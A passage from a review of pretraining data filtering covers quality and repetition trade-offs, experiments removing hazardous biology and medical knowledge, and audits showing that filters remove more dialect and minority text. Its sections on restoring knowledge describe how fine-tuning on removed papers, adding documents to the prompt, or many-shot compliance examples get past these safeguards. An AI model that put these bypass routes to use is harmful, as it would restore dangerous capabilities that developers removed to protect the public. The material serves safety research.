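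Their explanation is that good examples start out more useful but lose their value through repetition. They model the error after n examples as a·n^b + d, where b is negative and a more strongly negative b means more useful data. On the (k+1)th viewing of an example, b shrinks to

b·(1/2)^(k/τ),

with τ as the number of repeats that halves it. Once the good examples have lost enough value, new mediocre ones are more useful. Fitting these numbers separately for each level of quality lets a developer predict the best mixture for a given budget without training on every combination. The crossing point for CLIP need not apply to language models, partly because CLIP learns by comparing pairs with one another, so the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the pool.

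Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, studied the question in language models and found results more favourable to filtering. Ten passes over DCLM-Baseline gave better results than one pass over the corpus it was selected from, which was ten times larger. This required adjusting weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero and discourages memorisation. Models with 12.6 billion parameters scored 48.9 after ten passes with the usual weight decay and 52.3 with double, compared with 55.0 after one pass over ten times as much text of equal quality. Some of the harm usually blamed on repetition therefore comes from not adapting the training method to it.

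The advantage disappeared when too little distinct text remained for the size of the model. Fang and colleagues also found that when text was scarce, the best results came from including more copies of higher-scoring documents, an approach similar to the soft weights described earlier.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports the most extreme test. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto trained models repeatedly on the same text until they stopped improving or the computing budget ran out. They compared 670 million tokens of raw web text with five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it, and measured how well the models predicted three collections of cleaner text. With 15 million parameters, a model trained on the unfiltered text never looked likely to catch up with those trained on four of the filtered versions. But with 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the unfiltered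 text eventually did better than those trained on any of the five.

This doesn't contradict Fang and colleagues, who gave the larger corpus only one pass. A larger pool also takes longer to exhaust. A one-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over the pool of 670 million tokens before unfiltered text beat filtered text, but about ten passes over one of 10 billion. Extrapolating to the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would beat text selected by a common set of rule-based filters at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times the figure they cite for the largest existing pre-training runs, so the result is no reason for today's developers to give up quality filters.

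Large models also tolerated deliberately added junk. Adding web documents with their words in random order harmed the smallest model but helped the 330-million-parameter one, given enough training. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains both "France" and "Paris". Mohri and colleagues expect false statements to be more harmful, because a model can't learn the right capital from pages that consistently give the wrong one. For a few school and university subjects, they found at least ten times as many web documents supporting the correct answer as contradicting it.

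They offer a simplified mathematical model of why size matters. A linear predictor of rank r can learn at most r independent patterns. If the patterns in the data have strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and different tasks have inputs that do not overlap, the lowest possible error is

σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + … + unavoidable noise.

If junk contributes one pattern of strength 2 and good text contributes one of strength 1, a predictor of rank 1 learns the junk and gets the good text wrong, so a filter would help it a great deal. A filter doesn't help a predictor of rank 2, which learns both patterns. Real networks are far more complicated, but this may be why filters look more valuable in experiments on small models than they are for large ones.

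*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) covers datasets in which some examples are wrong, and derives the conditions under which a subset chosen by an imperfect judge of difficulty and correctness beats the full dataset. Which of the two is better can change abruptly with the amount or quality of the data, and experiments on image recognition agreed with the predictions. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the best number of repeats depends mainly on the subject and somewhat on the size of the model. It was higher for subjects where the model reached a lower loss. A rule such as "no more than four passes" may therefore not suit every kind of text.

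### Four definitions of quality

All these experiments use a single number for quality. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) divided quality into four criteria, asking GPT-3.5 which of two texts had the better writing style, contained more facts and trivia, had more educational value, or required more expertise to understand. They used 250,000 comparisons for each criterion to train a model to score individual documents. They then selected 30 billion tokens from a 260-billion-token corpus by each criterion and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each selection.

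The experiments used two selection methods. One took only the highest-scoring documents, as a threshold does. The other drew documents at random with weights proportional to exp(score/2), so that lower-scoring ones still had a chance. The table gives average accuracy on ten tasks and perplexity (lower is better) on ordinary held-out text.

| Criterion | Accuracy, top only | Accuracy, weighted | Perplexity, top only | Perplexity, weighted |
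|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 44.9 | 44.9 | 8.96 | 8.96 |
| Writing style | 43.4 | 45.0 | 10.53 | 8.90 |
| Facts and trivia | 45.8 | 46.2 | 10.56 | 8.91 |
| Educational value | 46.7 | 46.7 | 10.59 | 8.91 |
| Required expertise | 43.9 | 46.0 | 11.54 | 8.93 |

Selecting texts for educational value improved accuracy about as much as training on 50% more randomly chosen text. Selecting for good style, perhaps the most familiar meaning of quality, hardly helped. Training only on the top-ranked documents made every model worse at predicting ordinary text, even when its accuracy rose. Selecting only texts that demand expertise improved reading comprehension by 1.9 points but reduced common-sense reasoning by 6.3 points. Selecting texts that require little expertise improved results on all three common-sense tasks, presumably because people rarely explain everyday life in expert prose.

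Each criterion also favours pages by different people. Wettig and colleagues applied the weighted selection to a collection of web pages in which people and organisations describe themselves. They kept 10% overall, so a social role kept at a lower rate loses share. Selecting for style kept 8% of pages by YouTubers and hackers. Selecting for facts kept 6% of pages by manicurists and 7% by seamstresses, and selecting for educational value kept 6% of pages by bands and 7% by DJs and drummers. Selecting for expertise kept 6% of pages by people who called themselves "mommy" or "quilter", against 22% by postdoctoral fellows. Taking only the top documents made these differences much larger.

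### Losses that benchmarks miss

Developers usually choose a quality threshold by comparing benchmark scores. Penedo and colleagues chose theirs to balance scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as MMLU and ARC, against scores on tests such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely ending to a short description. These tests consist of edited English, with almost no dialect or everyday conversation, so a filter could remove most informal writing without lowering any of the scores.

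An appendix to *The FineWeb Datasets* contains evidence that something like this happened. It compares how well models trained on the two corpora predict different kinds of text. The last column converts the change in perplexity into additional loss per token.

| Text | FineWeb perplexity | FineWeb-Edu perplexity | Change in loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 | −0.25 |
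| Academic papers | 12.2 | 10.2 | −0.18 |
| General web pages | 14.5 | 18.3 | +0.23 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 | +0.23 |
| Tweets, white-aligned | 98.5 | 192.4 | +0.67 |
| Tweets, African American | 246.9 | 575.1 | +0.85 |

The educational filter made models better at predicting mathematics and academic prose but worse at predicting informal text. The largest loss was on tweets associated with African American speakers. The model trained on FineWeb was already much worse at predicting these than white-aligned tweets, so the filter widened an existing gap. FineWeb-Edu was large enough to train these models without repeating data, so repetition did not cause the losses.

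A model that assigns low probability to a dialect spelling may still correctly answer a question that contains it. In Wettig and colleagues' experiments, perplexity was an unreliable guide to how well models performed tasks. The benchmarks used to choose the threshold contain no questions with dialect spellings, so they can't show whether models that predict a dialect less well also understand it less well. Li, Fang and colleagues say their own tests should be extended to areas including fairness, safety and other languages.

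At the budgets most developers have, quality filters often raise the scores that developers measure, while making the model worse at predicting text that those scores don't cover. The general claim that filtering reduces capability is therefore wrong for these filters. The smaller pool also cannot explain much of the harm from light toxicity filters. If a developer removes 5% of the 1-trillion-token pool, training at the 500-billion budget still requires no repetition, and at the 5-trillion budget effective data falls by less than 1%. When such a light filter makes a model noticeably less capable, the cause is probably the content of the discarded documents.

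## Experiments on removing dangerous knowledge

Developers can train a model to refuse questions about biological weapons, but the model still contains what it learned about them in pre-training. If they publish the model's parameters, anyone can train it further until it answers. Unlearning methods, which try to erase a subject from a model after pre-training, have the same weakness, because a few hundred steps of further training usually bring the subject back. A knowledge filter keeps the subject out of the pre-training data, so an attacker has to teach it to the model.

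### Keeping hazardous biology out of a model

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test with questions written by experts about harmless facts related to weapon-building, such as the properties of viruses used in gene therapy. The researchers did not measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

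Many of its questions can be answered without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest of the four options gives a score of 46%, where chance is 25%. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model is never shown the options together, and checked which of the four answers it gave the highest probability.

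Their filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology. Documents with two or more of these terms go to a classifier, which judges the text as a whole. About 92% of documents never reach the classifier, so building and running both stages took only 0.83% as much computing power as training the model. The researchers' "strong filter" omits the classifier and removes every document the blocklist flags, which is 8.42% of the pre-training documents.

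Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and exercises. The filtered models repeated a small part of their remaining text to reach the same total. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four combinations of filters. The last column is the average of four general benchmarks.

| Filter on the web text | Filter on the final 50 billion tokens | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General benchmarks |
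|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. With the options shown, they stayed about ten points above chance, perhaps because some questions still give away their answers. General ability hardly changed. The apparent gain in the third row comes almost entirely from the last-word test, LAMBADA, where the score rose from 47% to 54%. LAMBADA scores also rose by eight to ten points when the researchers briefly trained two of the models on exam questions, so filtering probably didn't cause this gain.

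Anthropic ran a similar experiment with a wider target, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, replaced the documents they removed with others from a larger pool, so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores for general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly. However, the unfiltered model had so little knowledge of the subject that a filter could not remove much.

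Chen and colleagues also varied the threshold. Their classifier gives each document a harmfulness score, and the result above comes from removing documents that scored over 0.939. Changing the threshold changed how much weapons knowledge and how much useful knowledge the model lost. When the filter was too aggressive, ordinary chemistry and biology suffered most. Mathematics results went up at some thresholds and down at others, which looks like noise. Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding how much ordinary science to give up, and a company that sells to laboratories might choose differently from one that sells a writing assistant.

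### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard each text whole, even though an article on farming may contain a single paragraph about food poisoning. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. About 77% of the documents in their educational web corpus contained at least one medical token. A document classifier marked 18% of the documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter would therefore discard a lot of harmless text and still leave medical passages in the rest of the corpus.

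Nobody had labelled such a corpus token by token, so Rathi and Radford produced the labels automatically. They started with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They used a language model to describe the features and pick out the medical ones, then kept the 600 with the most reliable descriptions. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then added any neighbouring token that activated even one, and repeated this until nothing changed. This lets the label cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

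This procedure took too much compute to run on a whole corpus, so they used its labels to train a classifier that needs much less. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word such as "virus" can be a medical or a computing term.

They tested two ways of using the labels. Let m_i be 0 if token x_i is medical and 1 if it is not. With loss masking, training maximises

Σ m_i · log π(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)).

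The model reads the medical tokens as context but never learns to predict them, as in Wang, Finlayson and colleagues' method for toxic text. With removal, the researchers also replace each medical token in the context with a blank marker. If x̃ is the text with these blanks, training maximises

Σ m_i · log π(x_i | x̃_1, …, x̃_(i−1)).

If a filter flags "catheter" in the sentence "The nurse removed the catheter and went home", a model trained with loss masking can still learn what tends to follow the word, and so form some idea of what a catheter is. Removing the word prevents this, but the model then has to learn from a sentence with a word missing.

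The researchers trained models with 521 million parameters on data from which they had filtered out between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Token filtering consistently harmed the models' performance in biology less than document filtering did, for the same harm to their performance in medicine.

They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect of filtering as a slowdown, C_f/C_b. Here C_f is the computing power used to train the filtered model, and C_b is the computing power an unfiltered model would need to reach the same prediction error on medical text. For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. After token removal, the model therefore predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power.

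The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering, because unfiltered models improve at medicine faster than filtered ones as they grow. The figure of 7,000 is less certain than this trend. The largest model has about 30 times as many parameters as the smallest and trained on about 30 times as much text, so it used roughly 900 times as much computing power. The figure therefore probably depends on extending the trend for unfiltered models to models smaller than any in the series.

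Prediction error also overstates the success of a method that directly stops a model from learning to predict certain words, so Rathi and Radford gave the largest models examination questions as well. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical examinations. Token filtering slightly lowered the biology score but did not lower scores in other sciences or the humanities.

When the researchers asked open questions about health, the token-filtered models gave far fewer coherent answers than the unfiltered one, and even fewer correct ones. Some answers repeated the same phrase, while others were fluent but false. When asked how adults usually get botulism, one model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media. A person who doesn't know that the developer filtered out a subject could take such an answer seriously, so developers still need to train a filtered model to respond that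 it lacks the information.

Filtering also has to start early. When Rathi and Radford left the first 40% of training unfiltered, the slowdown was about ten times smaller. They suggest that a company could train a filtered model for the public and then train a copy on the removed text for trusted users, for far less than the cost of a second full training run.

### When the labels are wrong

O'Brien and colleagues report that 44% of the documents their blocklist removed belonged to the target domain (its precision) and that it caught 98% of the target documents (its recall). *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites these figures as evidence that filtering discards good text, but attributes them to the classifier instead of the blocklist.

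The blocklist's precision on real web text was probably much lower than the 44% measured in the test, which consisted mostly of scientific papers and texts rewritten from them. The only ordinary web pages in the test were ones that the blocklist had already flagged. O'Brien and colleagues had a large language model judge about 75,000 flagged web pages, and it considered only 11% of them hazardous, according to the totals in their paper. Adding the classifier at an ordinary threshold of 0.5 also reduced the share of pre-training documents removed to 0.94%, about a ninth of what the blocklist removed alone. So around nine in ten of the documents that the strong filter discarded were probably false positives. The recall figure is uncertain too, because the test contained no web pages that the blocklist had missed.

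Some false positives remained after the researchers added the classifier, partly because they set it to discard any document with more than about a 1% estimated chance of being hazardous. The discarded texts included a report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia article on a cancelled college basketball tournament, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. Such losses would hardly affect scores on general benchmarks, which contain few questions about the economic and social effects of the pandemic.

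Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they tested their classifiers on texts a language model had written in answer to harmless and harmful questions. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. A large model given written instructions scored 0.96, and a small model trained for the task scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so they tried using it to recheck the documents the small one had flagged. With this second check, filtering no longer lowered the finished model's score on the weapons questions, which was slightly higher than that of the model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial texts they had used to compare the classifiers.

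Rathi and Radford measured the effect of errors by flipping some of their labels at random. If a classifier has accuracy a and the researchers flip a share r of its labels, the new error rate is

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

The best classifier agreed with the automatic labels for 89% of tokens. Flipping a tenth of its labels therefore raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. A small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective when the rate was low, but had less effect when it was already high.

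A stricter threshold can partly make up for a poor classifier. If the developer removes everything that looks even slightly medical, almost no medical text gets through, and a large model can still learn other subjects from what remains. In the experiments, strict filtering gave larger models a better balance between losing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge, but it made them somewhat worse at everything. As the theory of scorer errors predicts, compensating in this way also removes acceptable text.

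Shilov and colleagues propose a different method, knowledge localisation, which needs labels only for the clear cases. Before training, they reserve a small part of the network's parameters for the target domain. Training on documents labelled as belonging to that domain changes only these parameters. For documents labelled harmless, they switch the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled documents change the whole network. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

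The method helps with unlabelled target documents. By the time the model is trained on them, the reserved part of the network already handles the subject better than the rest, so most of the further learning happens there too. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how strongly unlabelled documents changed each part.

One experiment tested localisation on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. The localised model reserved one of every 32 attention heads and 64 of every 2,048 units in the other layers for Spanish. As more of the Spanish text was left unlabelled, a model trained on filtered data quickly learned Spanish, while the localised model lost much less of its protection. But the localised model was worse at English than the filtered one.

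Localisation was also tested on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target and labels that included a real classifier's mistakes. It gave a better balance than either of two filters, one that removed only the biology articles and one that also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. Localisation slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%. The largest model had only 254 million parameters, so the experiments were far from commercial scale. One attraction for developers is that a single training run produces two models, one with the reserved part removed and one that keeps it for trusted users.

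### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for 10,000 steps on about 24,000 papers (305 million tokens) of the kind the filter had removed. The filtered models still scored lower on hazardous biology than the unfiltered one. The unlearning methods they tested failed after less than a tenth as much training. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text with no relevant biology quickly reversed the unlearning, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

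A single run of that length would cost about $50 at 2026 prices, so computing power is not much of an obstacle to such an attack. Obtaining the text may be a larger one. Producing the WMDP tests and their accompanying collections of papers cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that genuinely dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

That protection disappears when the removed data is public, as it is for most proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, so researchers can write it as a string of letters and train a model to predict missing letters, much as they would with words. The trained model can also estimate how a mutation would affect a protein, which is useful in medicine but might help someone design a dangerous virus. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026)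 trained such models, with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, on data with and without viral proteins.

Filtering worked better as the models grew. The researchers compared the models' predictions of the effects of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that equals 1 when both rank the mutations identically. From the smallest to the largest model, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases. One virus family accounted for most of the damage to predictions for viral proteins, while some others were hardly affected.

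Further training on the removed proteins restored almost all the lost performance. Bringing the largest filtered model up to the unfiltered model's level at predicting missing letters in viral proteins took between $47 and $79 of computer time. The cost rose with model size and might become an obstacle for much larger models, but at these sizes the filter offers little protection against anyone with modest technical skill and access to public databases. More encouragingly, removing some virus families mainly affected predictions for those families. The models did not generalise from the families they had seen to the missing ones, so controlling access to data on a few dangerous viruses could limit what models can do with those viruses without making them much worse at others.

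Suppression, in which Glarou and Jaggi also train the model to predict some removed documents badly, makes relearning harder, especially in larger models. Its advantage over filtering alone was about 20-fold at one billion parameters but only threefold at 113 million. This advantage also depends on the measure. When the test was answering medical questions rather than predicting medical papers, a token-filtered model of the same size had caught up by the end of the attack.

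Glarou and Jaggi's experiments also show that how little a model knows at the end of training does not reliably predict how long it will stay ignorant. The optimiser, the program that adjusts the parameters, keeps a running record of recent changes. When they used one record for both ordinary training and suppression, the model seemed to have lost far more medical knowledge than with separate records, but it regained almost all of the difference within the first few steps of an attack. Rathi and Radford found a similar pattern with unlearning. The unlearned model started with about three times the prediction error of the token-filtered model, but needed only a thirteenth as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model.

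Suppression also makes false positives more harmful. If a classifier mistakes a biology paper for a medical one, filtering only removes that paper from the training data, whereas suppression may train the model to do badly on it.

The amount of text needed to undo a filter varies widely between studies. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens and Shilov and colleagues' after about 85 million, while O'Brien and colleagues' had not caught up after 305 million. This may be partly because of what the researchers measured. A hundred thousand tokens, about the length of a novel, cannot contain much of medicine, but may be enough to teach a model the vocabulary and style of medical papers and so reduce its prediction error. O'Brien and colleagues tested their model with questions that require specific facts. But Shilov and colleagues also measured prediction error, so the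 choice of measure cannot fully explain the variation. Comparisons between methods within one study are therefore more informative than the absolute numbers.

The studies also disagree about the effect of model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less medical text to recover, as a proportion of their pre-training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more. Some of the difference may be because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training text, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount.

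An attacker may be able to get around filtering without retraining the model, by putting the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of papers about hazardous biology. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. The researchers largely prevented this by adding circuit breaking, an unlearning method that disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous text. But no defence they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying the text in the prompt.

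A filter therefore offers limited protection once a model can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the documents without the model. However, a capable model could also explain the documents and connect them. Access to outside documents can also be useful to a company that keeps its model's parameters private. The company could offer everyone the filtered model and give only vetted researchers a version connected to a library of restricted papers.

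### Facts, dispositions and refusals

These results are more favourable to filtering than the experiments on toxic text, in which filtered models were sometimes easier to prompt into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove knowledge but not "propensities", their term for tendencies to behave in a certain way. A model needs only ordinary words and a certain manner to be abusive or comply with a harmful request, and it can learn these from almost any text. But a particular fact about a virus appears in few documents, and a model trained on none of them cannot easily produce it.

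To test this, they attacked two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on all the text and one on text without toxic and harmful material. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and it was considerably more vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. This fits the hypothesis, but these models were much smaller than the ones in the biology experiments and were trained differently, so the kind of content removed is not the only difference between the two sets of experiments.

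The distinction also leaves out skills, such as planning an experiment or working out why one has failed. These are neither single facts nor manners of speaking, and multiple-choice questions hardly test them. A capable enough model might also reconstruct missing facts from the general science that the filter leaves in. Rathi and Radford raise the related possibility that much larger models could learn a dangerous skill from the few documents the filter misses. O'Brien and colleagues' models had 6.9 billion parameters and Rathi and Radford's had at most 1.8 billion, so their experiments can't rule out either possibility.

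Rathi and Radford used their largest models to test whether removing knowledge of a subject makes a model harder to train to refuse questions about it, as might be expected because models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising toxicity. They trained each model to refuse health questions and answer other questions normally, then tried new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused other questions almost as often as health questions.

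Rathi and Radford attribute the success of token removal to how easily a model can tell medical text from other text. Medical terms are largely new to a model that has never trained on them, so it can learn to refuse whenever a question is full of unfamiliar words. Toxic comments consist mostly of familiar words and are toxic because of how the writer combines them. In a further test that supports this explanation, small token-filtered models separated medical text from other text about as well as an unfiltered model, but were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse a whole subject, but would struggle to make it answer questions about one branch and refuse those about another.

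### What developers disclose

Several large developers mention filtering of this kind in their models' system cards and technical reports. O'Brien and colleagues cite 2025 statements by Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and observe that none gives precise details of what text the company removed, how much it removed, what method it used, or how it checked the result. In early 2026 Rathi and Radford wrote that most leading developers used "basic data filtering" for safety, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

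Chen and colleagues' account of Anthropic's experiment is more informative than these statements. It compares the classifiers and gives the chosen threshold and the scores before and after filtering. But it omits the size of the model, the share of documents removed, and whether Anthropic used the filter for any released Claude model. The threshold of 0.939 is hard to interpret without the share removed, because nobody outside Anthropic can run the classifier that produced the scores.

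Developers of biological models have described their filtering more specifically. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed a large set of viral proteins and published how this affected the model's predictions for viral and other proteins.

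Companies have a good reason not to publish the text they remove, because it would be a ready-made collection of hazardous documents. O'Brien and colleagues kept theirs private for this reason, but they published their models, their filtering code, the share of documents removed and the blocklist's error rates. A company can therefore describe its filter in detail without releasing the removed text. Versions of their filter removed between 0.94% and 8.42% of the pre-training documents, and a system card that mentions only "filtering for hazardous biology" would fit any of them.

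## Audits of what filters remove and whose text it is

Most audits examine open corpora such as C4, or filters rebuilt from developers' published descriptions. Some measure how much text by a group a filter removes, such as pages in African American Language (AAL). Others measure how much text about a group it removes, such as sentences that mention transgender people, whoever wrote them. A filter can remove a lot of one and little of the other, because people mostly write about things other than their own identity, and outsiders write much of the web text about minorities.

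### What the C4 blocklist removed

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without its blocklist, leaving the other filters in place. The blocklist removed about 8% of the documents, reducing the corpus from 395 million to 365 million, but 21% of the tokens, presumably because longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word. The list was originally meant to keep obscene words out of a search engine's suggestions. It includes the word "sex", so it would remove a clinic's page on sexual health.

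One audit sorted 100,000 of the documents that a filter had removed into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics.

To compare dialects, Dodge and colleagues assigned each document to its most probable variety, using a classifier that other researchers had built from about 60 million tweets. The classifier learned which words are typical of areas with different populations by combining each tweet's location with census data. It estimates how likely a text is to be AAL, Hispanic-aligned English, White Mainstream English (WME, the variety associated with White Americans and common in edited text) or something else. The blocklist removed 42% of the AAL documents and 32% of the Hispanic-aligned ones, but only 6.2% of the WME documents and 7.2% of the rest.

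The difference in removal rates is large, but it explains only a small part of why C4 contains so little AAL. The finished corpus is 97.8% WME and 0.07% AAL. Without the blocklist, the AAL share would be about 0.11%, or one document in 900. Earlier steps, such as the language filter with its strict minimum score of 0.99, may also have removed some AAL, but Dodge and colleagues did not measure dialects there. The crawl is also geographically uneven. Servers in the United States hosted 51% of a sample of C4's pages. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is an imperfect guide to where text comes from, since a Nigerian business may use an American server.

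For text about groups, Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 patterns of words that refer to gender, sexual orientation, race or religion. They measured how closely each mention m went with removal r, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(m, r) = log [P(m and r) / (P(m)·P(r))] = log [P(r | m) / P(r)].

The second form shows that the value is zero if the filter is as likely to remove documents with the mention as any others, and positive if it is more likely to remove them. Words for sexual orientations, including "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", had the highest values, well above those for races and ethnic groups.

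A high value does not show that the removals were mistakes. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed documents and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. These false positives included pages about same-sex marriage and dating. Most of the other documents were presumably pornography, which the filter's designers wanted to remove. The sample is so small that the percentages could easily be off by ten points or more.

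Dodge and colleagues predict that models trained on such a corpus will perform poorly on text from and about minorities. They audited the corpus but did not train any models on it, so they did not test this prediction.

### What quality filters favour

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) ran their rebuilt version of GPT-3's quality filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. School newspapers suit this test because their writers are of similar age and cover similar subjects, while each school's address indicates how wealthy and well educated the area is.

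They could match 968 of the schools to official statistics. They then used a regression to estimate how much each factor changed a school's average score, on a scale of 0 to 100, holding the others constant. Moving from a fully rural county to a fully urban one added 6.9 points, and moving from an area where no adults had degrees to one where all did added 5.9. Doubling the median house price added one point, and doubling the number of pupils added 0.6.

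Each effect is modest, but they add up. By these estimates, a school in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical house costs $800,000 would score about 12 points more than one in a fully rural county where 20% have degrees and a typical house costs $100,000. All the factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools, so the filter does not simply sort schools by wealth. The statistics also describe the neighbourhood rather than the students who wrote the articles.

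An article's subject made a bigger difference. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points more than one about food. Doubling the length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5. The comparison between schools did not control for subject or length, so students at urban schools may score better partly because they write longer articles about national politics.

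The filter's scores also had little relation to other measures of good writing. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources scored about the same. In 12,100 essays from an English proficiency test, the scores were only weakly related to the examiners' marks and depended much more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored at least 50 points higher than essays on any other question. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction.

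*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covers a much broader range of writers. Lucy and colleagues collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where the owners describe themselves, and extracted each owner's interests, occupation and location. They then ran ten filters on another page chosen at random from each site. They set most of the filters to discard the lowest-scoring 10% of pages.

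The GPT-3-style classifier removed 33% of pages from home inspectors' sites and 23% from estate agents'. A classifier that used only Wikipedia as its example of good text removed about 20% of pages from dental assistants and from people who called themselves "momma". When Lucy and colleagues instead kept only the top 10% of pages, the Wikipedia classifier kept about a third of those by sopranos and composers. These classifiers behave largely like subject filters, keeping more of an occupation's pages if its usual subjects are common in the reference collection. Less prestigious occupations lost slightly more of their pages.

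Some results don't fit the idea that filters favour the powerful. Lucy and colleagues found that nearly all the filters removed a larger share of organisations' pages than of individuals', though they had expected organisations to do better because they can afford editors. The rules from Google's Gopher model removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Organisations' pages tend to be shorter, with more repetition and symbols. The researchers also found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its gross domestic product.

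Geography mattered most for the filters that detect English. One of these filters was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Many East Asian sites sell industrial equipment, and product lists score badly wherever they come from. But pages from Asia still had the lowest scores on all the English detectors after Lucy and colleagues controlled for subject and length. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and others contained names of people and places that the detectors misclassified as foreign text.

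The data had already passed a mild English filter, so the writers least likely to pass were missing. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, whereas developers apply several in a row. They did not examine race or gender, which people seldom state on such pages. They also note that removal is not always a harm, because some people would rather keep their writing out of a model's training data.

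### Why toxicity classifiers penalise AAL

Toxicity classifiers learn from texts that people have labelled, so they can learn the labellers' mistakes. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train such classifiers. In both, the more a tweet's vocabulary resembled AAL, the more likely annotators were to label it offensive (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive (0.35).

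They then trained a classifier on the first collection and tested it on tweets it had not seen. Among tweets that the annotators had labelled harmless, it wrongly marked 46% of those in AAL as offensive, but only 9% of those in WME. The classifier had therefore exaggerated the annotators' tendency to label AAL as offensive. This may be partly because it saw relatively little harmless text in any dialect. The collection's creators had searched Twitter for terms from a database of hate speech, and 77% of the resulting tweets were labelled "offensive".

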